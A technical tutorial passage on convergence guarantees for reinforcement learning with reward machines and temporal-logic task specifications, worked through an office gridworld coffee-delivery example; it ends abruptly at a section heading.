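# Formal guarantees in compositional reinforcement learning from logical task specifications

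## Tasks, labels and machines: the background

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent tries actions, observes the results, collects numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In compositional reinforcement learning from logical specifications, a person first writes the task in a formal language, either as a temporal logic formula or as a finite-state machine. An algorithm then breaks the task into subtasks, learns a way of acting for each, and combines them. For example, "Fetch coffee and bring it to the office" becomes two subtasks, reaching the coffee and reaching the office.

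A formal language gives the task an exact meaning, so researchers can prove things about what the agent learns. They may prove that learning converges, that the resulting behaviour is the best possible, that it completes the task, or that it does so with at least a stated probability. Each proof depends on both the algorithm and assumptions about the agent's environment. These assumptions are often implicit in a definition, so it helps to work through the definitions slowly, using one small example.

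### The office gridworld

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the reward machine in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* and illustrated it with the office gridworld, a toy environment that later papers have also used. An agent moves up, down, left or right over the floor of an office building. Some squares are marked as coffee (c), mail (m), the office (o), decorations (d) or one of four locations, A, B, C and D. The agent picks up coffee, delivers it to the office or breaks a decoration by stepping on the corresponding square. The running example is the task of fetching coffee and bringing it to the office without breaking any decoration.

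*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent always moves in the intended direction, unless it walks into a wall, in which case it stays where it is. In the paper's example, a coffee square is at (3, 6) and the office is at (4, 4).

### Decision processes and Q-learning

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the gridworld, the state is the agent's square.

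A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth move adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return, so discounting favours quick routes.

The Q-function of a policy, q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For an optimal policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

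q\*(s, a) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max<sub>a′</sub> q\*(s′, a′) ]

The optimal value of an action in a given state, written q\*, is the reward the action brings now plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states it may lead to. An agent with q\* can act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in each state.

The agent does not know p, so it cannot compute that average. Tabular Q-learning estimates q\* from experience instead. The algorithm stores one number per state and action, and after each move from s to s′ it shifts the stored number part of the way towards what the agent has just seen:

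q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max<sub>a′</sub> q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate. When s′ ends the episode, the target is just r. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) used α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in its gridworld experiments. We use those values here, start all estimates at zero, and for now reduce the errand to "reach the office", with a reward of 1 on arrival. Value then spreads backwards from the goal, one square at a time. The first time the agent steps down from (4, 5) into the office, the estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.5, the next time to 0.75, and then to 0.875. If the agent now steps from (4, 6) down to (4, 5) for the first time, it earns no reward, but the estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875, about 0.39.

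Tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan's proof also requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace. Most practical systems replace the table with a neural network, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the guarantee then no longer holds.

### Labels, and what "static" means

The coffee task does not fit this model as it stands. The agent should earn a reward of 1 for stepping into the office with coffee and 0 for doing so without it, but it is on the same square in both cases. The reward depends on the history, so it is non-Markovian.

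The first step in fixing this is to name the events that matter. Each event is a proposition, true or false at a given moment, and a label is the set of propositions true at that moment. For example, the label is {c} on a coffee square and {} on an empty one. Labels are produced by the labelling function L, which *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a set of "event detectors". Some authors let L depend only on the current state. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, lets it depend on the whole transition (s, a, s′), which makes it easier to name events that are changes, such as a movement.

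*Do It for HER* (2026) notes that reward-machine work, like much of the work on logical tasks, needs a separate implementation of the function that maps states to propositions. In a gridworld this function is a lookup table, but on a robot with a camera it may be a trained image classifier, which can make mistakes.

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kantaros and Wang (2024) state an assumption that most authors leave implicit. They call it "Static Environment", and it means that the propositions true at a state stay fixed over time, so obstacles and regions of interest do not move. They also assume that the agent observes the current state and its label at every step. Elsewhere, the static assumption is implied by writing the label as L(s), because a function returns one value per input. This rules out, for example, a coffee machine that is moved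 overnight. Adding the machine's position to the state allows it to move while keeping L a function, but then the agent must observe that position, and the 108 states become 108 × 108 = 11,664.

The proofs require static labelling, which means that the same observed state or transition always gets the same label and that this label is correct. Either condition can hold without the other. If a detector always labels mail as coffee, its labels are consistent but wrong, and Q-learning will converge to a policy that delivers mail instead of coffee. Labels can also be correct each time but vary by chance at the same state. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) models this by giving each label at a state a probability, with the ordinary MDP as the special case in which labels do not vary by chance.

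### The task in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about infinite sequences of labels. Its formulas combine propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and temporal operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that. Two more operators are abbreviations: F φ, "eventually φ", stands for "true U φ", and G φ, "always φ", stands for ¬F¬φ. The coffee task becomes:

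¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o))

The agent breaks no decoration until it gets coffee, and from that moment breaks none until it reaches the office. A second formula looks like a translation of the same English sentence:

G ¬d ∧ F(c ∧ F o)

This one is stricter because it forbids broken decorations forever, even after the coffee has arrived, so no finite stretch of behaviour is enough to establish that the agent has satisfied it.

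Computer scientists define the difference using good and bad prefixes. A good prefix is a finite sequence of labels that guarantees the formula holds, whatever labels follow, and a bad prefix is one that guarantees it fails. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) defines a formula as co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix, and as safe if every sequence that violates it has a bad one. The until version of the coffee task is co-safe. G ¬d alone is safe, because once a decoration breaks, the formula fails whatever happens next. The conjunction G ¬d ∧ F(c ∧ F o) is neither safe nor co-safe. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) uses a syntactic test for formulas in which negation applies only to propositions: such a formula is co-safe if its only temporal operators are X, F and U, and safe if they are only G and X.

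A task can be co-safe without having a deadline. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) uses "finitary" only for formulas with a fixed horizon H, such that the first H labels always decide the outcome. "Coffee within ten steps" is finitary, but the coffee task is not, because an agent that has gone a thousand steps without coffee has not yet failed.

Other tasks never finish. Patrolling the four marked locations is written as GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C ∧ GF D, which means that at every moment, a visit to each location is still to come. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives another example, FG green, which means reaching a green region and remaining there. Such formulas can be checked with a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts an infinite sequence if some run of the machine on that sequence passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

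Many authors interpret LTL over finite sequences instead of infinite ones, a variant called LTLf. The symbols stay the same, but some of their meanings change. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that GF φ and FG φ then both mean only that φ holds at the last step. An agent could therefore satisfy GF A just by standing on A when the episode ends. The finite reading is harmless for the coffee task. Camacho and colleagues write that task with G ¬d, which now applies only until the end of the episode, and add a clause that lets the agent reach the office with coffee only at the final step, so that it cannot collect the reward twice.

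Under either reading, the satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a trajectory it produces satisfies the formula. This probability is undiscounted and does not depend on how quickly the trajectory satisfies the formula.

### The reward machine

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that reads labels and pays rewards. In the definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues from 2020 it has five parts:

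- a finite set of machine states u;
- a start state u₀;
- a set of terminal states, possibly empty;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes a machine state u and a label σ to the next machine state δᵤ(u, σ);
- a reward function δᵣ.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number, while in the general form δᵣ(u) is a function of s, a and s′. The general form is needed when the reward depends on more than the label, as with a simulated running robot that receives a small penalty for the force it applies to its joints.

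The machine for the coffee task starts in u₀, which stands for "no coffee yet". A label containing d takes it to a terminal state, and a label containing c but not d takes it to u₁, "carrying coffee". Both transitions give reward 0. Any other label leaves it in u₀. From u₁, a label containing d leads to a terminal state with reward 0, and a label containing o but not d leads to a terminal state with reward 1. Any other label leaves it in u₁.

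Parac and colleagues trace a short trajectory through their version of the task:

| Move | Square reached | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | {} | u₀ | – |
| left | (3, 6) | {c} | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | {o} | terminal | 1 |

Suppose the agent skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4, 6). Its last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), is the same as in the table and yields the same label {o}, but the machine is still in u₀, where it stays and gives no reward. The machine state now contains the history missing from the square, so an agent that chooses actions based on the pair (square, machine state) again faces an ordinary Markovian problem, the product MDP.

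Definitions in the literature differ in small ways that can change what a theorem means. Parac and colleagues read a label for the starting square, whereas the machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues reads its first label after the first move. If an episode begins on a coffee square and labels depend only on the square reached, the agent has coffee immediately under the first convention but must come back for it under the second. Parac and colleagues also use separate accepting and rejecting states, whereas the 2020 definition treats both success and failure as terminal and distinguishes them only by reward.

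A reward machine in the general form can express any Markovian reward with one state. With more states, it can reward histories differently as long as a regular language captures the difference. A regular language is a set of finite sequences that some finite automaton can recognise. This covers sequences, loops, conditions, subtasks in any order, and prohibitions, but not unbounded counting. For example, a machine can reward the third coffee by using one state for each coffee so far, but no finite machine can give reward in proportion to the number of visits to a square. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) cites two extensions that go beyond this limit, counting reward automata and pushdown reward machines.

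LTLf is weaker still. De Giacomo and Vardi give "the sequence has even length" as a property that a finite automaton can check but no LTLf formula can state. Conversely, every LTLf formula can be turned into a finite automaton. Camacho and colleagues do this for each formula, run the automata side by side, and give the reward for a formula whenever its automaton enters an accepting state. They prove that the resulting machine gives the same reward as the formulas on every trajectory. But in the worst case an automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, and the combined machine can have as many states as the product of the separate automata's sizes.

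Tasks and machines are both defined over sequences of labels. If the designer provides no proposition for mail, no machine over those labels can reward mail delivery, however many states it has. Parac and colleagues therefore require the labels to keep enough of the history to determine the reward and when the episode ends.

### Three things that can be deterministic

The word "deterministic" is common in this literature and describes at least three different things. An environment is deterministic if each state and action lead to exactly one next state. The office used by Parac and colleagues is deterministic, but it would not be if the floor were slippery and "down" sometimes moved the agent sideways.

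An automaton is deterministic if each pair of machine state and label leads to exactly one next machine state. The coffee machine is deterministic even on a slippery floor, because slipping changes which labels arrive but not how the machine responds to them. Some infinite tasks, such as FG a ("from some point on, always a"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton, so *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) restricts the tasks it can handle by assuming a translation into one. Jackermeier and Abate use an automaton with a few jumps that read no label, and let the agent choose when to jump as an extra action. Kantaros and Wang use a Rabin automaton, whose more complex acceptance condition allows every LTL formula to be translated into a deterministic automaton.

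*Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2025) calls a policy deterministic if it always selects the same action in a given state. The policy and the automaton can both be deterministic even when actions have chance outcomes, and Kantaros and Wang look for a deterministic policy, with a deterministic automaton, in such an environment.

Only the environment's determinism is an assumption about its dynamics, and some guarantees need it. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) assume deterministic dynamics so that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the specification.

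### Composition in time and Boolean composition

Composition in time means running one subtask after another. The standard building block is the option, which consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In the coffee task, the option "get coffee" may start on any square while the machine is in u₀ and stops when the machine leaves u₀; "go to the office" does the same for u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues learn one option for each pair of connected machine states, and a higher-level policy picks among them. The choice is trivial for coffee alone, but when the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, the higher-level policy can learn to fetch the nearer one first.

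Boolean composition builds a single behaviour out of several goals that must hold at once. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the example of picking up an object that is both blue and a box, and they show why chaining options cannot replace this kind of composition. An agent with one option for blue objects and another for boxes can fetch a blue object and then a box. But it cannot rely on those options if the first object must be blue but have some other shape, and the second must be a box of some other colour, because each option ignores the other property. Prohibitions cause the same problem in the office environment, where an option trained only to reach coffee will walk over a decoration on its path. Skill machines combine Boolean composition with chaining by attaching a Boolean combination of already learned skills to each state of the task's machine.

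### Questions to put to a guarantee

When reading any theorem about such methods, it helps to ask what it guarantees, relative to which policies, after how much data, and under which assumptions about the environment.

Tabular Q-learning on the pairs of square and machine state is guaranteed to converge to the highest expected discounted return among all policies, including those that no chain of options could produce. This does not guarantee that the coffee arrives. The theorem covers only the limit and gives no number of steps after which the policy is good. It requires the world to be an MDP in which the agent can keep returning to every pair. The labels must be static and correct for the reward to mean what the designer intended. Moves need not be deterministic, so the theorem also holds on a slippery floor.

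Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead guarantee a satisficing policy, which completes the task within its constraints, though perhaps not by the best route. Their guarantee therefore does not compare the policy with others. Once the agent has learned its basic skills, it needs no further data for a new task. They assume that the goals are reachable and that every action has exactly one outcome.

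## Why Q-learning with a reward machine converges

Tabular Q-learning on pairs of square and machine state is guaranteed to converge only if those pairs form an MDP, which depends on the labels.

### The product MDP

In their 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues build an MDP whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. The actions and the discount factor stay as they were. The transition probabilities are

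p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

In state u, the machine assigns the reward for the transition (s, a, s′). Once it reaches a terminal state, it stays there and gives no further reward.

The only source of randomness in this formula is s′. Once s′ is drawn, the labelling function determines the label, and the label and u determine u′. The coffee task has 108 squares and two non-terminal machine states, so the agent has to choose actions in 216 pairs of square and machine state.

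In the original task, the reward for the last step into the office depended on the agent's history. In the product, that step becomes two separate moves with fixed rewards, 0 from ⟨(4, 5), u₀⟩ and 1 from ⟨(4, 5), u₁⟩. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning therefore apply, as Parac and colleagues note. Every policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other.

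### CRM: one move, one experience per machine state

Plain Q-learning on the product wastes information. An agent that enters the office without coffee learns only that doing so earns no reward. But the designer wrote the reward machine, so the algorithm can use it to look up what the same step would have earned with coffee.

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) does this after every move. The agent takes action a in s and arrives in s′. For every non-terminal machine state ū, whether or not the machine is really in it, the algorithm computes the next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′). It then makes an ordinary Q-learning update for each one:

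q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α · [ r̄ + γ · max<sub>a′</sub> q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ]

If ū′ or s′ is terminal, the target is just r̄.

Suppose the table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent walks from (4, 6) down to the office in three separate episodes, never carrying coffee. The real experiences all belong to u₀, earn nothing and leave the u₀ entries at zero. The synthetic experiences for u₁ change the table:

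| After walk | "Down" from (4, 6) in u₁ | "Down" from (4, 5) in u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The 0.225, for example, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5. When the agent first picks up coffee at (3, 6) and steps back to (4, 6), "down" already has the highest estimated value there and on the next square. Under plain Q-learning, the whole table would still be zero, and the agent would have to find the office again by chance. If learning continues, the values along the four-move route from (4, 6) via the coffee converge to 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

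CRM reworks Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), a 2018 algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues that keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every move. When Q-values are stored in tables, the two algorithms do the same arithmetic, and splitting CRM's table by machine state gives QRM. Both can also share experience between tasks. In the 2018 paper's example, three errands have 13 machine states between them, so each move updates 13 entries. The extra updates take more computation per step, but they can run in parallel.

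Splitting the task this way does not exclude the best policy. When the agent picks up coffee, the target for the u₀ entry includes the u₁ value of the agent's current square, so it depends on where the coffee was. Suppose one coffee square is two moves from the agent and ten from the office, while another is four moves from each. Using the nearer coffee is worth 0.9¹¹, about 0.31, and using the farther one is worth 0.9⁷, about 0.48. CRM learns to fetch the farther coffee, whereas an option trained only to reach coffee quickly would fetch the nearer one.

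### The theorem and its proof

By Theorem 4.1 of the 2020 paper, CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit for any MDP with a reward machine, as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The one-sentence proof relies on the argument in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992), so that argument has to be clear first.

Watkins and Dayan use an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate of one experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the newest on top, above a card with the initial estimates. To take action a in state s, the player goes down through the deck until a card matches both, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below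 it. On tails, the player keeps searching downwards. At the bottom, the player collects the initial estimate and stops.

The game is itself a decision process. Its optimal values with n cards are exactly the Q-learning estimates after n experiences, because the coin mixes new targets and old estimates in the same proportions as the update rule. As the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards converge to those of the real environment. The deck runs low only in the far future, which discounting makes negligible. The game's optimal values therefore converge to q\*, and so do the estimates.

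After each step, CRM adds one experience per machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that each of these experiences still follows the true transition probability for its pair of environment state and machine state, which is p(s′ | s, a). The next environment state s′ does not depend on the machine state, so a synthetic experience for u₁ is as fair a sample as the real one for u₀. The algorithm computes the next machine state and the reward, and these are correct if the machine and the label are right.

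The cards from one move all share the same s′, so they are not independent. The proof still holds because the game averages the cards of each pair separately. Watkins and Dayan's main theorem covers changing only one estimate per step, but they sketch an extension to several. The game must then allow more than one action at each level of the deck, and the rest of the proof still holds.

CRM slightly loosens the exploration condition. Each real move updates the Q-values for every machine state, so the agent has to try each action on each square infinitely often, but not separately with and without coffee.

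Plain Q-learning on the product has the same guarantee as CRM, so the theorem does not show that CRM is faster. The evidence for that is experimental. In the 2018 office experiment, which ran for 50,000 steps over four tasks, QRM learned to solve every task optimally, while plain Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) gives bounds on the time needed with reward machines when the objective is average rather than discounted reward.

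### The conditions

| Condition | Its role | Who or what has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states, actions and machine states, with a table entry for each combination | An update changes only its own entry | Environment and algorithm |
| Fixed transition probabilities that depend only on state and action | The cards have something to converge to | Environment |
| Labels that are a fixed function of the observed transition | The pairs form an MDP | Environment and detectors |
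| Correct labels | The reward matches the intended task | Detectors |
| A known machine | CRM can compute synthetic rewards | Designer |
| Bounded rewards and γ below 1 | The far future becomes negligible | Designer |
| Every action tried infinitely often in every state | Cards for every pair keep arriving | Exploration, and an environment that lets the agent return |
| Suitable learning rates | Chance averages out | Algorithm |

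Toro Icarte and colleagues allow γ = 1 in their definitions. Watkins and Dayan extend their theorem to that case only if the agent eventually reaches an absorbing state whatever it does. In the coffee task, an agent can walk into a wall forever, so the extension does not apply.

The learning rates for each state-action pair must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. A rate of 1/k on the k-th visit meets both conditions. A rate of 1/k² shrinks too fast. Its sum is only about 1.64, so learning can stall before it reaches the right value.

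A constant learning rate never shrinks, so random outcomes keep moving the estimate. Suppose "down" from (4, 5) works four times in five and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. When the agent has the coffee, the value of the move solves q = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × q, which gives about 0.976. With α = 0.5, a failed attempt lowers the estimate from there to 0.927, the next success raises it to 0.963, and it keeps fluctuating. Toro Icarte and colleagues used constant rates in their gridworlds, 0.5 in 2020 and 1 in 2018. The theorem does not permit a constant rate, but one is harmless if every move has only one outcome, because there is then no randomness to average out.

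In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified the convergence of ordinary Q-learning in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, partly because researchers had found serious errors in published convergence proofs. The verified theorem has narrower conditions. The agent must explore with one fixed policy that lets it reach any state-action pair from any other and does not return it to a pair only at fixed intervals. The learning rate at step t must be 1/(t + 2)<sup>ν</sup>, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead have the agent take a random action with probability 0.1 and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value, so its exploration policy changes as the estimates change. The verified theorem doesn't cover this changing policy or CRM's several updates per move.

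### Random moves are allowed, but labels must not depend on hidden history

The proof also holds when the dynamics are stochastic. On a slippery floor, p(s′ | s, a) gives several squares nonzero probability, and the real and synthetic cards are sampled from this same distribution. The rewards may be random too. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives an example in which the reward for ore depends on fluctuating market prices. Each machine transition has a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. QRM still finds an optimal policy if each update draws a sample from that distribution, and two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

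The proof can fail when a label depends on something the agent cannot see. Suppose the coffee machine is empty on half of all days and the agent cannot tell which. Stepping left from (4, 6) onto (3, 6) yields {c} if the machine has coffee and {} if it is empty. If the agent has not yet tried the machine today, its probability of moving from ⟨(4, 6), u₀⟩ to ⟨(3, 6), u₁⟩ is one half. If it tried a moment ago and got no coffee, the probability is zero. The pair and the action are the same in both cases, so p′ has no single value. The first step of the proof therefore fails, because the pairs do not form an MDP.

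In the card game, the frequencies on the cards now depend on how the agent explores, so they no longer converge to a property of the environment. Under plain Q-learning, which records only real experiences, half of the agent's attempts from u₀ succeed if it tries the coffee machine once a day. If it always tries once more after a failure, two days bring on average one success and two failures, so only a third of its attempts succeed.

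The proof breaks when the label depends on something that neither the observed transition nor the machine state records. Randomness in the labels does not break it by itself. If the coffee machine worked with probability one half on each visit, independently of the past, the product would still be an MDP with one more random step. Labels that are wrong in a consistent way do not break the proof either.

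Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, let the machine test the environment's state directly, with formulas such as "x = 3 and y = 6", so nobody has to write a separate labelling function for each environment. They prove the same kind of convergence theorem, again through a product MDP with parallel updates. The assumption remains in another form, because whether a formula holds must depend only on the observed state.

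### Reward shaping from the machine

The coffee task gives no reward until the end. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but the agent may learn to collect those instead of finishing the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced a form of shaping that avoids this risk. It adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for each move from x to x′, where Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the state.

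The discounted bonuses along an episode are γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀), then γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁), and so on. When they are added, everything cancels except −Φ(x₀) and a last term, which is zero if terminal states have potential zero and tends to zero if the episode never ends. Every policy's return from x₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling can make the learned policy suboptimal in some MDP. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

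Toro Icarte and colleagues compute a potential from a simple reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a small deterministic MDP in which the agent can pick any label it likes, solve it, and use the negated values as potentials. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, an agent with coffee could reach the office in one step, so u₁ has value 1 and u₀ has value 0.9. The potentials are −1 and −0.9, and the bonuses follow:

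| Machine transition | Original reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in u₀ | 0 | 0.09 |
| Get coffee (u₀ to u₁) | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reach the office with coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Break a decoration in u₀ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Break a decoration in u₁ | 0 | 1 |

Breaking a decoration at once now returns 0.9, but the other returns have risen by the same amount. The four-move errand returns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 2 = 1.629, and wandering forever without coffee returns 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from each gives the original returns: 0.729 for the errand, and 0 for both wandering and breaking a decoration at once. Toro Icarte and colleagues would have preferred to give the bad ending a worse potential, but the proof requires all terminal states to have the same one.

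Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it can slow learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proves that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as adding Φ to its initial table. Toro Icarte and colleagues started every entry at 2, so their shaping is equivalent to starting at 1.1 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. The true values there are at most 0.9 and 1, so shaping brings the initial values closer to the true ones while keeping them optimistic, which encourages the agent to try untested actions. Had they started at zero, the same shaping would have been equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1, below every true value. Wiewiora warns that with such pessimistic initial values, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

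### What neural networks change

This argument applies to Q-learning with a table, where updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network the estimates share parameters, so an update for one state-action pair also shifts the estimates for others, and the card-game argument no longer applies. Watkins and Dayan already noted that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. The product MDP is still valid, but there is no longer a proof that the learning algorithm solves it.

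CRM and QRM also stop being the same algorithm. QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. The two performed about equally well in a simulation where the agent has to touch coloured balls bouncing in a box in a given order, but QRM used networks with six layers of 64 units, while CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units. CRM is much easier to implement, since it only adds synthetic experiences to the stored data.

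Where the guarantee doesn't apply, CRM's results depend on the task. When a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points, CRM completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the underlying algorithm alone was still no better than random after 30 million steps. When the robot had to pass a chain of points and earned its reward only at the last one, CRM was unreliable because its synthetic experiences, like its real ones, rarely contained any reward. Shaping helped CRM and plain Q-learning in the gridworlds but did not help in the continuous environments.

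### Policies that take the automaton as an input

A policy trained by CRM applies only to the reward machines used in training. Other researchers train a single policy that takes the task as an input, so that a user can give it a new task at run time. Much of the evidence for this approach is experimental. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results on complex LTL tasks. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes a method that handles unseen tasks by pursuing only the next subgoal, and acknowledges that this is short-sighted.

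*Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) extends the product MDP so that each state pairs an environment state with a whole automaton, which represents the task that remains. When the agent picks up coffee, the task "coffee, then office" becomes "office". The reward is 1 when the remaining task becomes the automaton that always accepts, −1 when it becomes the one that always rejects, and 0 otherwise. The automata come from a finite set that is closed under these updates, so the product is a finite MDP.

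Their Theorem 1 follows directly. Suppose a learning algorithm is PAC in ordinary MDPs, meaning that with high probability the number of steps on which it acts noticeably worse than optimally is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP. Then it is also PAC in this product, with the number of states multiplied by the number of automata. The number of automata can be huge. With two unfinished states, one accepting state, one rejecting state and five possible labels, there are 4¹⁰ ways to choose the transitions, about a million, before merging automata that express the same task.

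A neural network cannot take an automaton as direct input, so an encoder first converts it into a vector. If two different tasks had the same vector, no policy could distinguish them. Yalcinkaya and colleagues define a distance between automata that is zero exactly when they express the same task. For each label, they add the difference between the two automata's rewards to the discounted distance between the resulting automata. The largest such sum is the distance. They train the encoder so that distances between its normalised vectors match these distances. Their Theorem 3 states that if the encoder maximises the training objective, the best policy given only the vectors is as good as the best policy given the automata.

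The proof relies on the automata being deterministic, but the environment may be random. The labelling function must again be a fixed function of the state.

The result applies to a perfectly trained encoder, but Yalcinkaya and colleagues say that their training method usually finds the optimum without being guaranteed to. They also assume that the encoder can give distinct tasks distinct vectors. The proof seems to require the stronger assumption that distances between vectors can exactly equal the distances between automata, which is not possible for every set of distances in ordinary space. They trained the encoder on automata with up to 10 states. In tests on sampled automata, including some with 11 to 20 states, no two different tasks received the same vector to within 10⁻⁸.

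## When the highest reward means the best chance of completing the task

The convergence theorem for reward machines concerns expected discounted return, but a person who writes a task in logic usually wants the policy with the highest probability of satisfying it. The policy that maximizes return can be a different one, in which case even an agent that learns perfectly does not learn the policy the person wanted.

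### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose an agent carrying coffee stands next to the office on a slippery floor. Stepping directly into the office succeeds with probability 0.9, but otherwise the agent slips onto a decoration and fails the task. A detour of 20 steps always succeeds. The reward is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise.

The shortcut has an expected return of 0.9 at any discount, because its only reward comes on the first move. The detour returns γ¹⁹. With γ = 0.99 this is about 0.83, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut and fails one time in ten, even though the detour always succeeds. The detour becomes optimal when γ¹⁹ exceeds 0.9, which requires a γ above about 0.9945.

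A discount above that value is no general cure, because a longer detour needs a higher one:

| Discount | Shortcut | 20-step detour | 200-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The threshold also rises with the reliability of the shortcut. If the direct step worked 99 times in 100, the 20-step detour would have the higher expected discounted reward only if γ were above about 0.9995. The designer would have to know the lengths and risks of the routes before choosing γ, but these are what the agent is supposed to learn.

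### Why deterministic dynamics remove the conflict

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single trajectory from each starting point. That trajectory either completes the task or does not, so the satisfaction probability is 1 or 0. Completion at step T returns γ<sup>T−1</sup>, which is positive, and failure returns 0. So if any policy completes the task, the policy with the highest return also completes it, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The discount only affects the ranking of successful policies, giving quicker ones a higher return. A randomised policy cannot do better, since its return is an average over such trajectories.

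For this reason, Nangue Tasse and colleagues "henceforth assume that the environment dynamics are deterministic" in their work on skill machines.

The argument also depends on the reward, which in their setting is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per move to encourage speed can bring the conflict back, even without randomness. With γ = 0.99, a 20-step delivery then returns about −0.99, while breaking a decoration on the first move returns −0.1.

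### No discounted reward works in every environment

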